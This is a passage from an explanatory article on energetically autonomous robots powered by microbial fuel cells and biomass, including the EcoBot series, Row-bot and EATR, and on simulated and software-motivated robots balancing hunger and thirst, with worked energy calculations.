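- *Communication.* The radio sent the reading to a computer up to about 30 m away.
- *Movement.* The light sensors controlled the two motors, as in EcoBot-I, and the robot turned toward the lamp.

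Melhuish and colleagues counted only three tasks. They left out processing, and the robot did very little of it. Each light sensor was connected to the motor on the opposite side, so the robot could steer toward the lamp without a program.

In the first set of experiments, EcoBot-II started 50 cm from a pair of hot halogen lamps. Using oxygen cathodes and fuelled by flies, it took a little over six hours to reach them. Its speed was about 8 cm an hour, compared with 2.4 m an hour for EcoBot-I. The temperatures it transmitted rose as it approached the lamps, which confirmed that the thermometer and radio worked.

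The second set of experiments tested endurance. The researchers put one fly in each of the eight cells, placed the lamps 6 m away and let the robot run until it stopped for good. It lasted 11 days on average and 12 at most, and covered about 2 m. At that rate it would have needed more than a month to reach the lamps.

### How much of the food became electricity

To find out how much energy a fly contains, Melhuish and colleagues dried houseflies, burned half-gram samples in pure oxygen and measured how much the heat warmed a container of water. A fresh fly weighs about 0.02 g, most of it water, and contains about 88 joules. The eight flies in an endurance run therefore contained about 701 joules.

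The researchers then compared the energy in each fuel with the electrical energy they got from it. The bench figures below are 27-day averages for cells connected to a resistor. The last column covers the robot's 50 cm runs.

| Fuel | Bench, ferricyanide cathode | Bench, oxygen cathode | Robot, oxygen cathode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sucrose | 2.48% | 0.22% | 0.07% |
| Rotten peach | 34.70% | 9.58% | 0.75% |
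| Dead flies | 10.75% | 15.90% | 0.39% |

The robot's efficiency figures are a poor guide to which fuel was best. Every run ended at the finish line, and the robot used between 2.4 and 2.7 joules to get there, whatever its fuel. The researchers had matched the fuels by weight, and peach and flies are mostly water, so the sucrose contained 3,400 joules, the flies 676 and the peach only 330. Peach had the highest efficiency mainly because it contained the least energy. Travel time is a better guide to the power each fuel gave. The robot needed 6.2 hours with flies, 7.7 with peach and 15.3 with sucrose.

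The endurance runs are more informative about flies, because the robot kept going until it could no longer move. It used 9.5 joules, or 1.35 percent of the energy in the flies. This was about 1.2 joules per fly, compared with about 13 in the bench tests. Some of the difference is because the bench tests lasted more than twice as long. The resistor in those tests also drew current at any voltage, whereas the robot could act only when its cells reached a certain voltage, so the cells may still have been producing a little current when it stopped.

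Before each run, the team drained the cells through a resistor for about a day to use up food left in the sludge, so that the robot would run on the flies. They stopped when the current fell to 35 microamps per cell, because draining the cells completely could have killed the bacteria. Some of the 9.5 joules may therefore have come from food still in the sludge. The researchers do not report a run with drained but unfed cells, which would have shown how much.

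### Pulsed behaviour

The motors needed far more power than the fuel cells could supply, so the robots stored energy in a bank of six capacitors, components that hold electric charge and can release it quickly. As a result, the robots alternated between waiting and short bursts of action, a pattern that Ieropoulos, Greenman and Melhuish (2003) called "pulsed behaviour" in *Imitating Metabolism*.

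A circuit with two voltage thresholds controlled the cycle. It kept the motors off until the capacitors charged to the upper threshold, then ran the motors to move the robot until the voltage fell to the lower threshold. With only one threshold, the motors would have cut out almost as soon as they started, because drawing current immediately lowers the voltage.

The energy that a capacitor releases as its voltage falls from *V*₁ to *V*₂ is

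*E* = ½*C*(*V*₁² − *V*₂²)

where *C* is its capacitance, the amount of charge it holds per volt. EcoBot-I's thresholds were 2.83 and 1.93 volts. EcoBot-II used 2.67 joules in 42 bursts on its fly-powered trips to the lamps, or about 0.064 joules per burst. If it had the same thresholds as EcoBot-I, its capacitors must have had a total capacitance of about 0.03 farads:

*E* = ½ × 0.03 × (2.83² − 1.93²) = ½ × 0.03 × 4.28 ≈ 0.064 joules

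The assumption about the thresholds is plausible, because eight cells at their working voltage of 0.35 volts give 2.8 volts, almost exactly the upper threshold.

Eight average cells, producing 160 microwatts together, would need just under seven minutes to supply 0.064 joules. The robot then used this energy in two or three seconds, at about 25 milliwatts, some 160 times the power the cells could provide directly. Each burst lowered the capacitors' voltage from 2.83 to 1.93 volts, and the next charge started from there. Because stored energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, about 47 percent of it remained after each burst.

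The length of the wait depended on how much power the cells were producing. Dividing the duration of each experiment by its number of bursts gives these averages:

| EcoBot-II experiment | Bursts | Hours | Average time per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm, flies, ferricyanide cathode | 40 | 2.19 | 3 minutes |
| 50 cm, flies, oxygen cathode | 42 | 6.19 | 9 minutes |
| 50 cm, peach, oxygen cathode | 38 | 7.71 | 12 minutes |
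| 50 cm, sucrose, oxygen cathode | 38 | 15.32 | 24 minutes |
| Endurance, flies, oxygen cathode | 150 | 264 | 106 minutes |

Melhuish and colleagues nevertheless summarised the endurance experiment as a burst about every 14 minutes for 12 days. That would be more than 1,200 bursts. At the 2 cm they give for each burst, the robot would have travelled about 25 m, but it travelled 2 m. Ieropoulos and colleagues reported the 14-minute interval for the 50 cm trips, when the flies were fresh. Over the whole endurance run, the robot used about 10 microwatts on average, a sixteenth of what eight cells produce at their average bench output.

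The energy per burst was almost the same in all five experiments, as expected with fixed thresholds. A weaker supply made the robot wait longer but did not change what it did when it moved.

### Food without foraging

People fed both robots by hand. The team injected sugar solution into EcoBot-I's cells and placed a fly in each of EcoBot-II's cells. They also wetted EcoBot-II's cathodes, usually once a day for the first five days of an endurance run, and added 10 ml of rainwater a week to replace water the cells lost. Melhuish and colleagues stated that EcoBot-II did not yet catch its food or remove its waste. The later EcoBot-III had machinery for both.

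Neither robot ever looked for food. Only the light sensors affected their movement, and the lamps had nothing to do with their energy supply. For the tortoises and the Khepera, a lamp marked the charger, but an EcoBot gained no energy by reaching its lamp and used up some of its food on the way.

According to Bristol Museums, the team planned to close this gap by using bait to make the robots fully predatory, since flies, unlike fallen apples, would come to the robot. Ieropoulos and colleagues pointed out that a trap with a chemical attractant needs no electricity. A robot that picked apples, by contrast, would have to recognise them, find its way to them and break them up.

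EcoBot-II also did not meet Melhuish and colleagues' own condition for energy autonomy, since it never used more energy than it started with. In the endurance runs, it started with 701 joules of flies and used 9.5 joules. It took only oxygen from its surroundings without help. The experiments did show for the first time that a robot can run for days on unprocessed food and air.

Between bursts, the robot sat idle until its capacitors had charged, then started again by itself. When the food was nearly gone, it stopped and stayed where it was. People could in principle have fed it again if the bacteria were still alive, and the team expected the bacteria to survive long periods in poor conditions.

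### Does waiting for energy require a new way of choosing actions?

The Bristol group's project web page predicted that food-powered robots would bring a "paradigm shift" in how engineers approach action selection, the problem of how a robot decides what to do next. A robot with a charged battery can usually act at once, but a robot with microbial fuel cells may have to store up energy for each action, so it has to treat doing nothing as a serious option. Melhuish and colleagues argued that such a robot must sometimes pass up actions it could take now to save energy for a more demanding one later.

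Suppose a robot's cells supply one unit of energy a minute, a radio message uses 2 units and a short drive uses 10. If the robot always picks the best action available at the moment, it will send a message whenever it has 2 units and never store enough energy to drive. It has to give up five messages for each drive, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what it expects to gain by moving.

The group also noted that a robot might need to interrupt its task to take food it happens to pass, such as a fallen apple. It might also need to hold energy in reserve for a long trip to its next meal or to report an unexpected event immediately. According to Ieropoulos and colleagues, the robot would have to track the charge in its capacitors, the rate at which its cells were refilling them, and the food left in the cells, because a simple low-battery warning would not be enough.

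EcoBot-II made none of these decisions. Its circuit started a burst at one voltage and ended it at another, and each burst powered the motors, the thermometer and the radio together. Ieropoulos and colleagues noted that sharing the energy among these tasks made EcoBot-II slower than EcoBot-I, but the designers had settled that trade-off when they built the circuit. Ieropoulos told The Engineer that the team deliberately let EcoBot-I run out of energy on its way to the light, so that it would sit idle and recharge. Both robots had very little motivational autonomy, because the thresholds determined when they moved and the lamp determined where they went.

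The claim is therefore a reasonable prediction about more capable robots, but the EcoBots provide no evidence for or against it, because they needed only a switch with two settings. The idea is also less new than "paradigm shift" suggests. McFarland and Spier had already studied robots that must divide their time between working and refuelling, and a robot parked at a charger also gives up work now to do more later. The EcoBots differed in that they could recharge anywhere and had to wait before almost every movement.

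Nobody ran an EcoBot on a battery for comparison, but with the same sensors and motors and a steady supply of power, it would probably have driven to the lamp without stopping. The robot paused because it was short of energy, and it headed for the light because of how it was wired.

Sludge bacteria in the fuel cells keep making sulphide, which stores chemical energy, even when nothing is drawing current. The longer a cell stays disconnected, the stronger its burst when reconnected. Ieropoulos and colleagues estimated that changing the timing of the charging circuit could improve the robot's performance as much as tenfold. A robot that could adjust this timing itself would have to decide how long to wait for a stronger burst, a choice the team left for later work.

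## EcoBot-III and later robots with artificial digestion

EcoBot-II depended on people for its food and water, and nothing removed its waste. The Bristol group's next robot, EcoBot-III, collected its own food and water and expelled what it could not digest. The group presented it in 2010, and the European Union contributed €320,000 to the project, according to CORDIS's *Waste powers autonomous robots*.

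### One feeding cycle

EcoBot-III had the shape of a bin and carried 48 microbial fuel cells around the outside, where air could reach them. Edwards (2010) describes two tiers of 24. The team designed two ways for the robot to eat. Pheromones and ultraviolet light would attract flies to it, or it could fetch liquid food such as partly treated sewage. With liquid food, as The Engineer explains, a cycle went roughly like this:

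1. The robot moved along a stainless steel track to a supply of wastewater and drew some in. It also collected tap water, which the cathodes needed.
2. An artificial stomach stirred the food while enzymes broke it down into a soup that the bacteria could use more easily.
3. A pump sent the soup to the upper tier of fuel cells, where bacteria fed on it and produced a current.
4. Surplus liquid spilled from the upper tier into the lower one, then into a trough that returned it to the supply tank. Food that the bacteria had missed on the first pass could therefore go round again.
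5. Undigested sediment collected in the stomach. Every 24 hours a pump squeezed it along a tube, much as a colon does, and out into a litter tray.

The review *Microbial fuel cells* calls EcoBot-III the first self-sustainable robot with its own circulatory system, and the first to take in food, digest it and expel the waste. Expelling the waste dealt with the build-up that had stopped EcoBot-I.

### Seven days in EcoWorld

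The team tested the robot in EcoWorld, an enclosed, temperature-controlled arena. Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues (2010) report in *EcoBot-III* that it ran on sludge for seven days before a pump broke and people had to intervene. EcoBot-II, which had no pumps, had run for an average of 11 days on a single meal.

Each of EcoBot-III's cells could sustain about 50 microwatts. The 48 cells together could supply about 2.4 milliwatts, 15 times the average output of EcoBot-II's eight cells. The Engineer gives the figure per cell as 50 watts, which must be a mistake, since a cell at 0.7 volts would have to deliver more than 70 amps to produce that much power.

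Almost all of this electricity must have gone to keeping the robot running. Its job in EcoWorld was to fetch food and water, process them and get rid of the waste, so that it could keep doing the same. *Microbial Fuel Cells for Robots and other Applications* (Ieropoulos, 2019) lists only one other use of energy for the robot, telemetry, which is the sending of measurements to a distant receiver. A robot that also did a job for its owner would need extra energy for that work.

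Edwards reports that EcoBot-III used about 1 percent of the energy in its food, close to the share EcoBot-II used in its endurance runs. At that rate, it would need about 20,700 joules of food to generate 207 joules of electricity, its output over a day at full power. A robot living on houseflies, which contain 88 joules each, would have to catch about 236 a day.

EcoBot-III's seven-day run doesn't prove that it lived on what it collected. EcoBot-II had run for longer on the food people gave it at the start, so EcoBot-III's first load of sludge may have supplied part of its energy. The pumps would have used up that load faster, but only a run with an empty food supply could show how much faster. Ieropoulos told The Engineer that for the next robot, EcoBot-IV, the team would work out how long the starting energy could last and attribute any running time beyond that to flies the robot had caught.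 This would have tested Melhuish and colleagues' condition for energy autonomy, which EcoBot-II had not met.

### Collecting food without searching for it

EcoBot-III collected food but did not search for it. Its track led to wastewater and tap water that people kept in fixed places, so the robot could not get lost and did not have to recognise food. The fly trap required even less of the robot, because the flies would come to it. SlugBot, by contrast, could find slugs but could not digest them.

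Searching for food is harder than following a track to it because the robot uses energy on trips that may not end at food. If only one trip in four does, each meal has to supply the energy for four trips. On a track, each meal has to supply the energy for only one trip, and the robot's designers know in advance how much energy that trip uses.

The group hoped to avoid much of this difficulty by sending robots to places with plenty of food. *EcoBotIII* (2012) reports that in November 2012 the University of the West of England showed EcoBot-III running on sewage from a treatment works at Saltford, near Bristol. The local water company, Wessex Water, was a partner. The Engineer describes an idea for robots that would roam the sewers, clearing blockages and mapping conditions. Such a robot would still have to find its way around, but it would usually have food nearby.

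### EcoBot-IV and the move to urine

Ieropoulos planned to put EcoBot-IV in a closed arena with maggots, which would turn into flies for the robot to catch. The machine in *Waste to Real Energy*, by Ieropoulos, Ledezma and colleagues, fed more simply. A motorised gantry delivered food to its 24 fuel cells, each holding 6.25 ml. This automated the job that people had done for EcoBot-II, but the robot still did not have to travel to get food.

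The stack had half as many cells as EcoBot-III but produced between 2 and 2.5 milliwatts, about the same as EcoBot-III's estimated output. Its cells had also been running for four years, much longer than any EcoBot had kept moving. The bacteria in a fuel cell can far outlast the pumps and motors around them if someone keeps feeding them.

The team then disconnected the stack from the robot, fed the stack urine and used it to charge a mobile phone. After just over 12 hours of charging, the phone could make a call of 4 minutes and 20 seconds. That is nearly three hours of charging for each minute of talk, much like EcoBot-II's pattern of long waits and short bursts of activity. A second stack, with 12 larger ceramic cells, produced four times as much power from urine as from a laboratory feed of acetate and yeast extract. Each ceramic cell cost about £1 to make.

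Much of the group's later work went into stationary systems that run lights and charge phones. These systems don't need to forage, because their users supply the urine that fuels them. Ieropoulos's 2019 lecture describes urinals at the Glastonbury music festival that more than 1,000 people used each day, supplying about 500 litres of urine, as well as trials in Kenya and Uganda. According to Bristol Robotics Laboratory's *Bristol BioEnergy Centre*, a company called Robial now aims to develop the technology commercially.

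The laboratory's project list dates EcoBot-IV to 2015 and describes it as "Miniaturisation and Multiplication", which refers to using many small fuel cells instead of a few large ones. Ieropoulos's lecture goes straight from EcoBot-III to a swimming robot.

### Row-bot

Row-bot is a swimming robot that floats on dirty water and propels itself with paddles, like a water boatman insect. Its stomach is a single microbial fuel cell (Philamore, Rossiter and colleagues, 2015, *Row-bot*). The cell's voltage is too low to run a motor, so a circuit steps it up. According to New Atlas, the paddles have a hinged membrane that spreads out to push against the water and folds on the way back to reduce drag.

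Rossiter, Winfield and Ieropoulos (2017), in *Eating, Drinking, Living, Dying and Decaying Soft Robots*, describe how it is meant to feed. When its energy runs low, Row-bot opens a mouth at the front and a waste gate at the back, then rows forward so that fresh water flows through and replaces the old. It closes both and waits for some hours while the bacteria feed and a capacitor stores the energy. To keep going, it has to satisfy

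*E*_meal > *E*_rowing + *E*_mouth

where *E*_meal is the energy it gets from one load of water, *E*_rowing is the energy it spends on moving, and *E*_mouth is the energy for opening and closing the mouth and waste gate.

Philamore and colleagues found that a meal yielded more energy than the robot needed to fetch the next one. But they tested the fuel cell and the moving parts separately, and inferred that the two would work together. The University of Bristol's *A row-bot that loves dirty water* therefore made a prediction when it stated that the combined systems could make the robot totally independent, given enough energy in the water.

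A related floating robot shows how narrow the margin can be. It had a soft mouth, folded from a sheet of plastic, and a 25 ml fuel cell. Philamore, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Energetically Autonomous Foraging Soft Robots*, give these figures for one feeding:

| | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|
| Electricity from the fuel cell, in tests with a fixed resistor | 10.40 |
| Energy stored in the capacitor after the voltage step-up | 2.64 |
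| Energy used to work the mouth and move the robot | 1.81 |
| Energy left over | 0.83 |

A 0.33-farad capacitor charged to 4.0 volts stores ½ × 0.33 × 4.0², or 2.64 joules, by the same formula used for EcoBot-II's bursts. Most of the electricity was lost before it reached the capacitor, so a more efficient step-up circuit could help this robot more than better food.

The surplus of 0.83 joules had to last until the next feeding, about two weeks later. The researchers fed the robot 25 times between day 45 and day 401, each time waiting until its output had fallen below one microwatt. Spread over two weeks, the surplus would supply about 0.7 microwatts continuously. Any circuit that stayed on to monitor the energy level and trigger feeding would have to use less than that.

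No single machine did everything in the table. In the feeding tests, a motor fixed to the side of the tank pulled the robot 20 cm through the water on a string, and people refreshed the liquid before every meal. The figure of 1.81 joules came from a copy with more efficient motors and no bacteria. The researchers charged its capacitors with as much energy as a meal supplied, and an outside power supply ran the circuit that switched the motors on and off. With the first machine's ordinary motors and hobbyist control board, one feeding used 345 joules, about as much as 131 meals could supply.

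New Atlas reported a similar gap in Row-bot, whose builders still planned to add control and switching circuits powered by the fuel cell. In an earlier NASA study, *Low Power Microrobotics*, a microbial fuel cell charged a capacitor that then powered a robotic locomotion system, but the test did not include feeding.

The distance to the next meal also matters, because a longer trip costs more energy but doesn't make the meal any larger. If moving costs *k* joules a metre, the farthest a robot can go for its next meal is

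*d* = (*E*_meal − *E*_mouth)/*k*

If 1 of the 1.81 joules worked the mouth and the other 0.81 moved the robot 20 cm, moving took about 4 joules a metre, and the robot could travel at most about 40 cm before it had to eat again. This would be enough in a pond with food everywhere, but a robot that had to look for food could search less than half a metre every two weeks.

When the researchers left out the 20 cm trip in the tank for two feedings, the robot stored 2.87 joules, compared with an average of 2.86 joules for three feedings with the trip. Opening and closing the mouth was enough to renew the water. Skipping the trip improves the energy balance, but the result also means that the robot had no need to travel in this experiment. It moved only because the trip was part of a fixed feeding routine.

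### EATR, a plan for a robot that burns plants

Burning plant matter releases energy much faster than bacteria can. The US company Robotic Technology Inc. planned a military vehicle, the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR), that would gather twigs, leaves and other plant material to burn. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the work through an $850,000 small-business project, according to Biodiesel Magazine.

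The project demonstrated one part, the steam supply for an engine. In July 2009 the company's partner, Cyclone Power Technologies, announced that it had joined a compact biomass furnace to a steam generator and produced enough steam for a 16-horsepower, six-cylinder engine, according to Renewable Carbon's *Peaceful Diet*. Sixteen horsepower is about 12 kilowatts, or five million times the output of EcoBot-III's fuel cells.

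The announcement set off alarm about a robot that might eat people, and the companies replied that it would be vegetarian. Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist* noted that the hard part was still to come, which was getting the robot to find suitable plants, tell them from other objects, pick them up and feed them into the furnace. Robotic Technology Inc. describes this foraging as the purpose of the project, and also describes later stages of development and the option of running on ordinary fuels such as gasoline. EATR is evidence that a furnace can power a large robot, but not that such a robot can forage, because none of these accounts describes a finished vehicle that gathered its own fuel.

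### How much a food-powered robot could do

In a 2021 paper on temperature sensors made from microbial fuel cells, Greenman and colleagues described the sensors as a step toward a "living" robot between a mouse and a rat in size. Other engineers have recently made the robot itself out of food. Electronics360 describes a soft gelatin actuator, a part that bends when gas fills it, with an edible battery that makes the gas from baking soda and citric acid. The device carries its whole supply from the start and does not look for more.

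Reviewers mostly cite the older robots. *Recent Applications, Challenges, and Future Prospects of Microbial Fuel Cells* gives Gastrobot and the first three EcoBots as its examples, and *Becoming Sustainable, The New Frontier in Soft Robotics* calls demonstrations of robots powered by microbial fuel cells rare. The second review attributes this to the cells' low power for their weight, which makes them a poor match for strong motors, and suggests that they may suit soft or very light robots better.

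Other fuel cells produce much more power for their size. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* gives about 1 milliwatt per square centimetre for biological fuel cells, 60 for cells that run on methanol, and 300 to 400 for polymer electrolyte cells, which can run on hydrogen. The robots' cells produce less than even the lowest of these figures. The soft-mouthed feeder's cell peaked at about 23 microwatts from 20 square centimetres of membrane, roughly a thousandth of a milliwatt per square centimetre.

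At 50 microwatts a cell, a small onboard computer drawing 5 watts would need 100,000 of EcoBot-III's cells, and a dog-sized walking robot drawing 300 watts would need 6 million. Each added cell also adds weight that the robot must carry. A stationary installation avoids that problem, but the urine-fed wall in Ieropoulos's lecture produced only 68 milliwatts, so running the computer would take 74 such walls.

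Storing energy helps only with tasks that a robot can do in short bursts. Even if EcoBot-III stored its whole output of 2.4 milliwatts, with nothing spent on pumps and no storage losses, it would need about 35 minutes to collect enough energy for one second of computing, and about 35 hours for one second of walking.

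## Simulated robots with a microbial power supply: testing what the constraint does

EcoBot-II needed about six hours to travel 50 cm on dead flies. At that pace, testing 100 controllers in each of 240 generations, as Floreano and Mondada did with the Khepera, would take more than 16 years. A simulation avoids that wait and also lets researchers vary the energy supply to see how the robot's behaviour changes, which nobody had done with the EcoBots.

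Lowe and colleagues, including three members of the Bristol group (Ieropoulos, Greenman and Melhuish), ran such a test in 2010. They replaced the sludge with a mathematical model of a set of microbial fuel cells, used artificial evolution to find controllers that could keep simulated robots running on the modelled power, and then altered the supply.

### Two needs at once

The simulated robot faced a two-resource problem. It had two needs, each met by a different resource, and would fail if it neglected either one. Lewis and Cañamero later used the same problem with a real robot, and in *Hedonic quality or reward?* (2016) they call it the simplest decision-making scenario.

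A robot with a single need only has to decide when to refuel. If it has two, one grows while it attends to the other. A robot that always turns to whichever need is larger can end up switching back and forth without satisfying either, which engineers call dithering. If each need grows by *r* units a minute and the two resources are *d* minutes apart, a robot that alternates between them is away from each for at least 2*d* minutes. It must therefore reduce the need by at least 2*rd* units on every visit, or it falls further behind each round.

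This problem arises naturally with a microbial fuel cell, because its bacteria need food and its cathode needs water. In the physical EcoBot-II, people supplied both.

### What evolved

In a companion study, *Microbial fuel cell driven behavioral dynamics in robot simulations*, Montebelli, Lowe and colleagues (2010) were the first to use a new fuel-cell model that was realistic but needed very little computing. A genetic algorithm, a common form of artificial evolution, adapted a simulated robot until it could keep both the water at its cathodes and the food energy at its anodes within viable limits. These two levels then helped determine how the robot behaved, including which resource it went for.

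Steels had arranged something similar in Brussels by multiplying the light reading by the battery's shortfall. In the fuel-cell simulation, evolution found the connection.

The levels in a fuel cell change much more slowly than the image in a camera, which gives even a very simple controller a kind of memory. If a controller reacts only to its present inputs but one of them is the water level, the robot can ignore a water source just after drinking and approach the same source an hour later. The level falls over time, so it serves as a record of how long ago the robot last drank.

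Montebelli and colleagues also compared two ways of spending the energy. One robot acted continuously, and the other used the pulsed behaviour that Ieropoulos and colleagues had described in the physical robots. Both strategies were viable, so a scarce supply did not force the simulated robot to act in bursts, although it had forced the real EcoBots to do so. A controller can correct a continuously moving robot's course as its food and water levels change, but a pulsed robot's controller has to account for the food and water lost while the robot waits between bursts.

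*Energy Constraints and Behavioral Complexity* (Montebelli, Lowe and Ziemke, 2011) addresses how limited energy affects the complexity of behaviour, using the case of "a robot with a living core", as its subtitle puts it. Only a physical robot would have a living core. In the 2010 simulations, equations represented the bacteria and the energy was simulated. To test whether scarce power makes behaviour more varied, researchers would also have to run the same robot with abundant power, because comparing continuous and pulsed behaviour under one kind of supply can't answer that question.

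Lowe and colleagues' robot moved through a three-dimensional simulated world and could turn its camera. Its controller was a version of a GasNet, a neural network whose units can send signals along their connections and also release a simulated gas. The gas changes how strongly other units respond, much as nitric oxide does in a brain. The controller combined input from the camera with the state of the robot's fuel cells.

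Two viable strategies for coordinating sensing and movement evolved. In both, the robot's activity followed a regular cycle, and Lowe and colleagues identified "motivation-like" states from these cycles. A neuroscience textbook that Lewis and Cañamero quote defines motivations as internal states that scientists infer to explain why an animal's responses vary. By that definition, a robot that approaches water at one point in its cycle and passes it by at another has something like thirst, although the researchers had not programmed a separate state for it.

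### Changing the constraint after evolution

Lowe and colleagues then changed the metabolic constraints under which the controllers had evolved. The robots adapted less well, and their ability to anticipate declined most clearly, even when the new constraints were much less severe.

The anticipation was modest, and Valenzo and colleagues describe it as simple active vision, in which the robot panned and tilted its camera. Still, it is interesting that a more generous energy supply spoiled the robot's use of the camera, because one might expect the robot to do at least as well as before. The result also shows that the fuel cells mattered to the evolved behaviour, since the change should not have affected a controller that ignored their state.

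Lowe and colleagues took the results as support for the broader hypothesis that a robot with motivational autonomy must have its motivation grounded in this way, and that such grounding is critical to adaptive behaviour and cognition.

A simpler explanation is that evolution had tuned the controllers to one pattern of energy loss, and they failed when that pattern changed. The Khepera can illustrate how an easier supply might cause such a failure. Suppose its controller leaves for the charger with 11 units of charge, and the trip takes 10 steps at one unit per step. The robot arrives with one unit left. If the battery drained half as fast, the robot would use only 5 units on the way and arrive with 6. It would be safer, but it would recharge earlier than it needed to. If the controller also timed its camera movements by the battery level, those would come at the wrong time too.

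Similarly, Floreano's test with the moved lamps shows that the evolved Khepera relied on the lamps to find its charger, not that robots in general need lamps to navigate.

Supporting the larger claim requires a comparison with robots that evolved without the constraint, but Lowe and colleagues' summary of their study mentions none. Valenzo and colleagues' reading, that the metabolic constraints "permitted" anticipation to evolve, lacks the same comparison. Anticipation did evolve under those constraints, but it might also have evolved without them.

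Researchers could test this by evolving a second population with unlimited energy and rewarding it for visiting the two resources alternately. If those robots learned to direct their cameras just as well, anticipation would not depend on a metabolism. A third population could have unlimited energy and a clock that runs down at the same rate as the fuel cells. This would separate the effect of needing energy from the effect of a slowly changing input, which may be all the controller used. Researchers could also continue evolution under the relaxed constraint. The Khepera populations recovered within 20 generations after Floreano moved their lamps, and if the fuel-cell robots recovered too, the damage would look like a temporary mismatch.

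*Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets*, a modelling paper on self-preservation in non-living systems, suggests another way to interpret the altered-constraint test. Some bacteria swim toward a chemical they can digest. If a mutant that can no longer digest the chemical still swims toward it, the swimming does not depend on the chemical's effect on metabolism. More generally, the paper uses a change in a system's needs to distinguish behaviour that responds to the system's viability from behaviour that merely tends to preserve it. Behaviour that responds to viability can adjust to a change that neither the organism nor its ancestors have encountered.

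By this standard, the fuel-cell robots did only partly well. Unlike the mutant bacteria, they were influenced by the state of their cells. But when their needs changed, their behaviour got worse instead of adjusting. They seem to have responded to particular patterns in the cells' levels, and these patterns were a good guide to their needs only while the constraint stayed as it was during evolution.

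### A robot with hunger and thirst in software

Lewis and Cañamero, at the University of Hertfordshire, gave a two-resource problem to a physical robot, a humanoid Nao whose needs were simulated in software. They designed its controller by hand and varied how strongly the sight of food or drink affected its choices.

The Nao walked around an arena 2 m square with coloured balls along the walls. Red balls were food and green balls were drink, and neither ran out. The robot "consumed" them by reaching out with its hand. It had one deficit for energy and one for hydration, each running from 0 to 100. Both rose by 0.4 points a second, and each bite or sip lowered the matching deficit by 10. If either deficit passed 100, the robot "died" and the run ended. A robot that started with both at 20 and never ate or drank would last 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

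The real battery had no part in this. The researchers took breaks of at least 10 minutes between runs in the first experiment to recharge it and let the joints cool. The deficits also rose at the same rate whether the robot was walking or standing. *Energy as a Common Currency for Understanding Embodied Evolution* proposes a simple form of bookkeeping that makes this kind of omission easy to see:

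*E*(next) = *E*(now) − *P* × Δ*t* + *E*(in)

Here *P* is the power the robot uses and Δ*t* is the length of the time step. In a real machine, *P* depends on what the robot does. For the Nao's simulated energy, *P* was constant, so an efficient route to the food helped only by saving time.

At each moment the robot calculated its hunger and its thirst with the same formula:

motivation = deficit + deficit × *α* × cue

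The cue was the apparent size of the largest matching ball in view, or zero if the robot saw none. When the cue is zero, the first term remains, so the robot still searches for a ball. McFarland and Spier's original rule did not ensure this.

The multiplier *α* determines how much the sight of a resource adds to the robot's desire for it. Lewis and Cañamero treat *α* as the effect of pleasure, which they define broadly as "liking". Their experiments measured how *α* affected behaviour and survival.

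A larger *α* makes the robot more persistent and more opportunistic. Suppose it has a thirst deficit of 60, a food cue of 5 and no drink in view. If it is already eating, it continues until its hunger deficit falls below 60/(1 + 5*α*), which is 40 when *α* is 0.1 and 15 when *α* is 0.6. If it is looking for drink and passes the same food with a hunger deficit of 30, its motivation to eat is 45 with the lower *α*, so it keeps going. With the higher *α*, its motivation to eat is 120, so it stops to eat even though its thirst deficit is larger.

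In some runs *α* was fixed at 0.1, 0.35 or 0.6, and in others it followed a simulated hormone, which the robot released whenever a deficit began to fall faster. One bite released 16 units, and *α* was a hundredth of the hormone level. A bite could therefore raise *α* from its background value of 0.1 to 0.26, and half of the increase was gone 3.3 seconds later. As a result, the robot was drawn more strongly to a resource only after it had begun to consume it.

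### Discomfort and death

To measure how well the robot was doing, Lewis and Cañamero combined its two deficits, *d*₁ and *d*₂, into a score for discomfort:

discomfort = 100 − √((100 − *d*₁)(100 − *d*₂))

They preferred this to an ordinary average because an average can make a dead robot look better off than a living one. A robot with deficits of 100 and 0 has died, but its average deficit is 50, while a living robot with two deficits of 60 averages 60. The formula gives the dead robot 100 and the living one 60.

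The first experiment used an easy arena, with four balls of each colour spread around the walls. In the second, a box blocked the view across the middle, with all the food on one side and all the drink on the other. The researchers ran each setting ten times in each arena, for up to six minutes a run. If a robot died, they scored its discomfort as 100 for the rest of the run.

| Setting of *α* | Mean discomfort, easy arena | Mean discomfort, divided arena | Deaths in ten runs, divided arena |
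|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 9 |
| 0.35 | 33.3 | 52.8 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 27.1 | 50.6 | 4 |
| Varying with the hormone | 39.7 | 61.9 | 5 |

No robot died in the easy arena, where responding most strongly to food and drink worked best. In the divided arena, the robot with *α* at 0.1 usually left a resource too soon. If each crossing took 50 seconds, for example, each deficit would rise by 40 points during a round trip, and the robot would need four bites at every stop to keep up.

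The robot with *α* at 0.6 had the lowest discomfort in the divided arena but died more often than the one at 0.35. Lewis and Cañamero explain that it tended to keep reducing its smaller deficit while the larger one approached the limit. Discomfort reflects both deficits, but the robot dies if either one reaches the limit. With only ten runs each, the difference between two deaths and four could easily be chance, but the difference between two and nine is much harder to attribute to chance.

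The hormone changed how the robot behaved more than it improved its survival. With a fixed *α*, the settings that made the robot more persistent generally made it more opportunistic too. With the hormone, the robot was about as persistent as with a fixed *α* of 0.35, but only about as opportunistic as with one of 0.1. In principle this suits the divided arena, where a robot should eat its fill but ignore distractions on the way to drink. Even so, five of the ten robots with the hormone died. Lewis and Cañamero point out that they had not tuned the hormone's settings, and argue that it has more potential than a fixed value.

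### Pleasure without nourishment

In the third experiment, the researchers made drink scarce, with two green balls and six red ones, and reduced the value of each bite or sip from 10 points to 7. They also gave some robots an extra 40 units of hormone for drinking or for eating, regardless of how much the deficit fell. They compare this to something tasting good whether or not it is nourishing.

Four of the ten robots without the extra hormone died, compared with one when the extra came from drink and three when it came from food. Mean discomfort fell from 57.6 to 50.1 with the extra from drink, and to 52.2 with the extra from food. Lewis and Cañamero had expected the first improvement but not the second, because it seemed unhelpful to make the robot even fonder of food, which was already plentiful. Their explanation is that the robot ate so much that thirst became by far its larger deficit,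 so it drank for longer when it finally found a green ball.

They conclude that pleasure unrelated to need can help a robot stay viable. The fall in discomfort supports this, but there were too few deaths to settle it. The benefit may also have had little to do with the source of the pleasure, because any extra hormone raised *α*, and higher fixed values of *α* had already reduced discomfort in the first two experiments.

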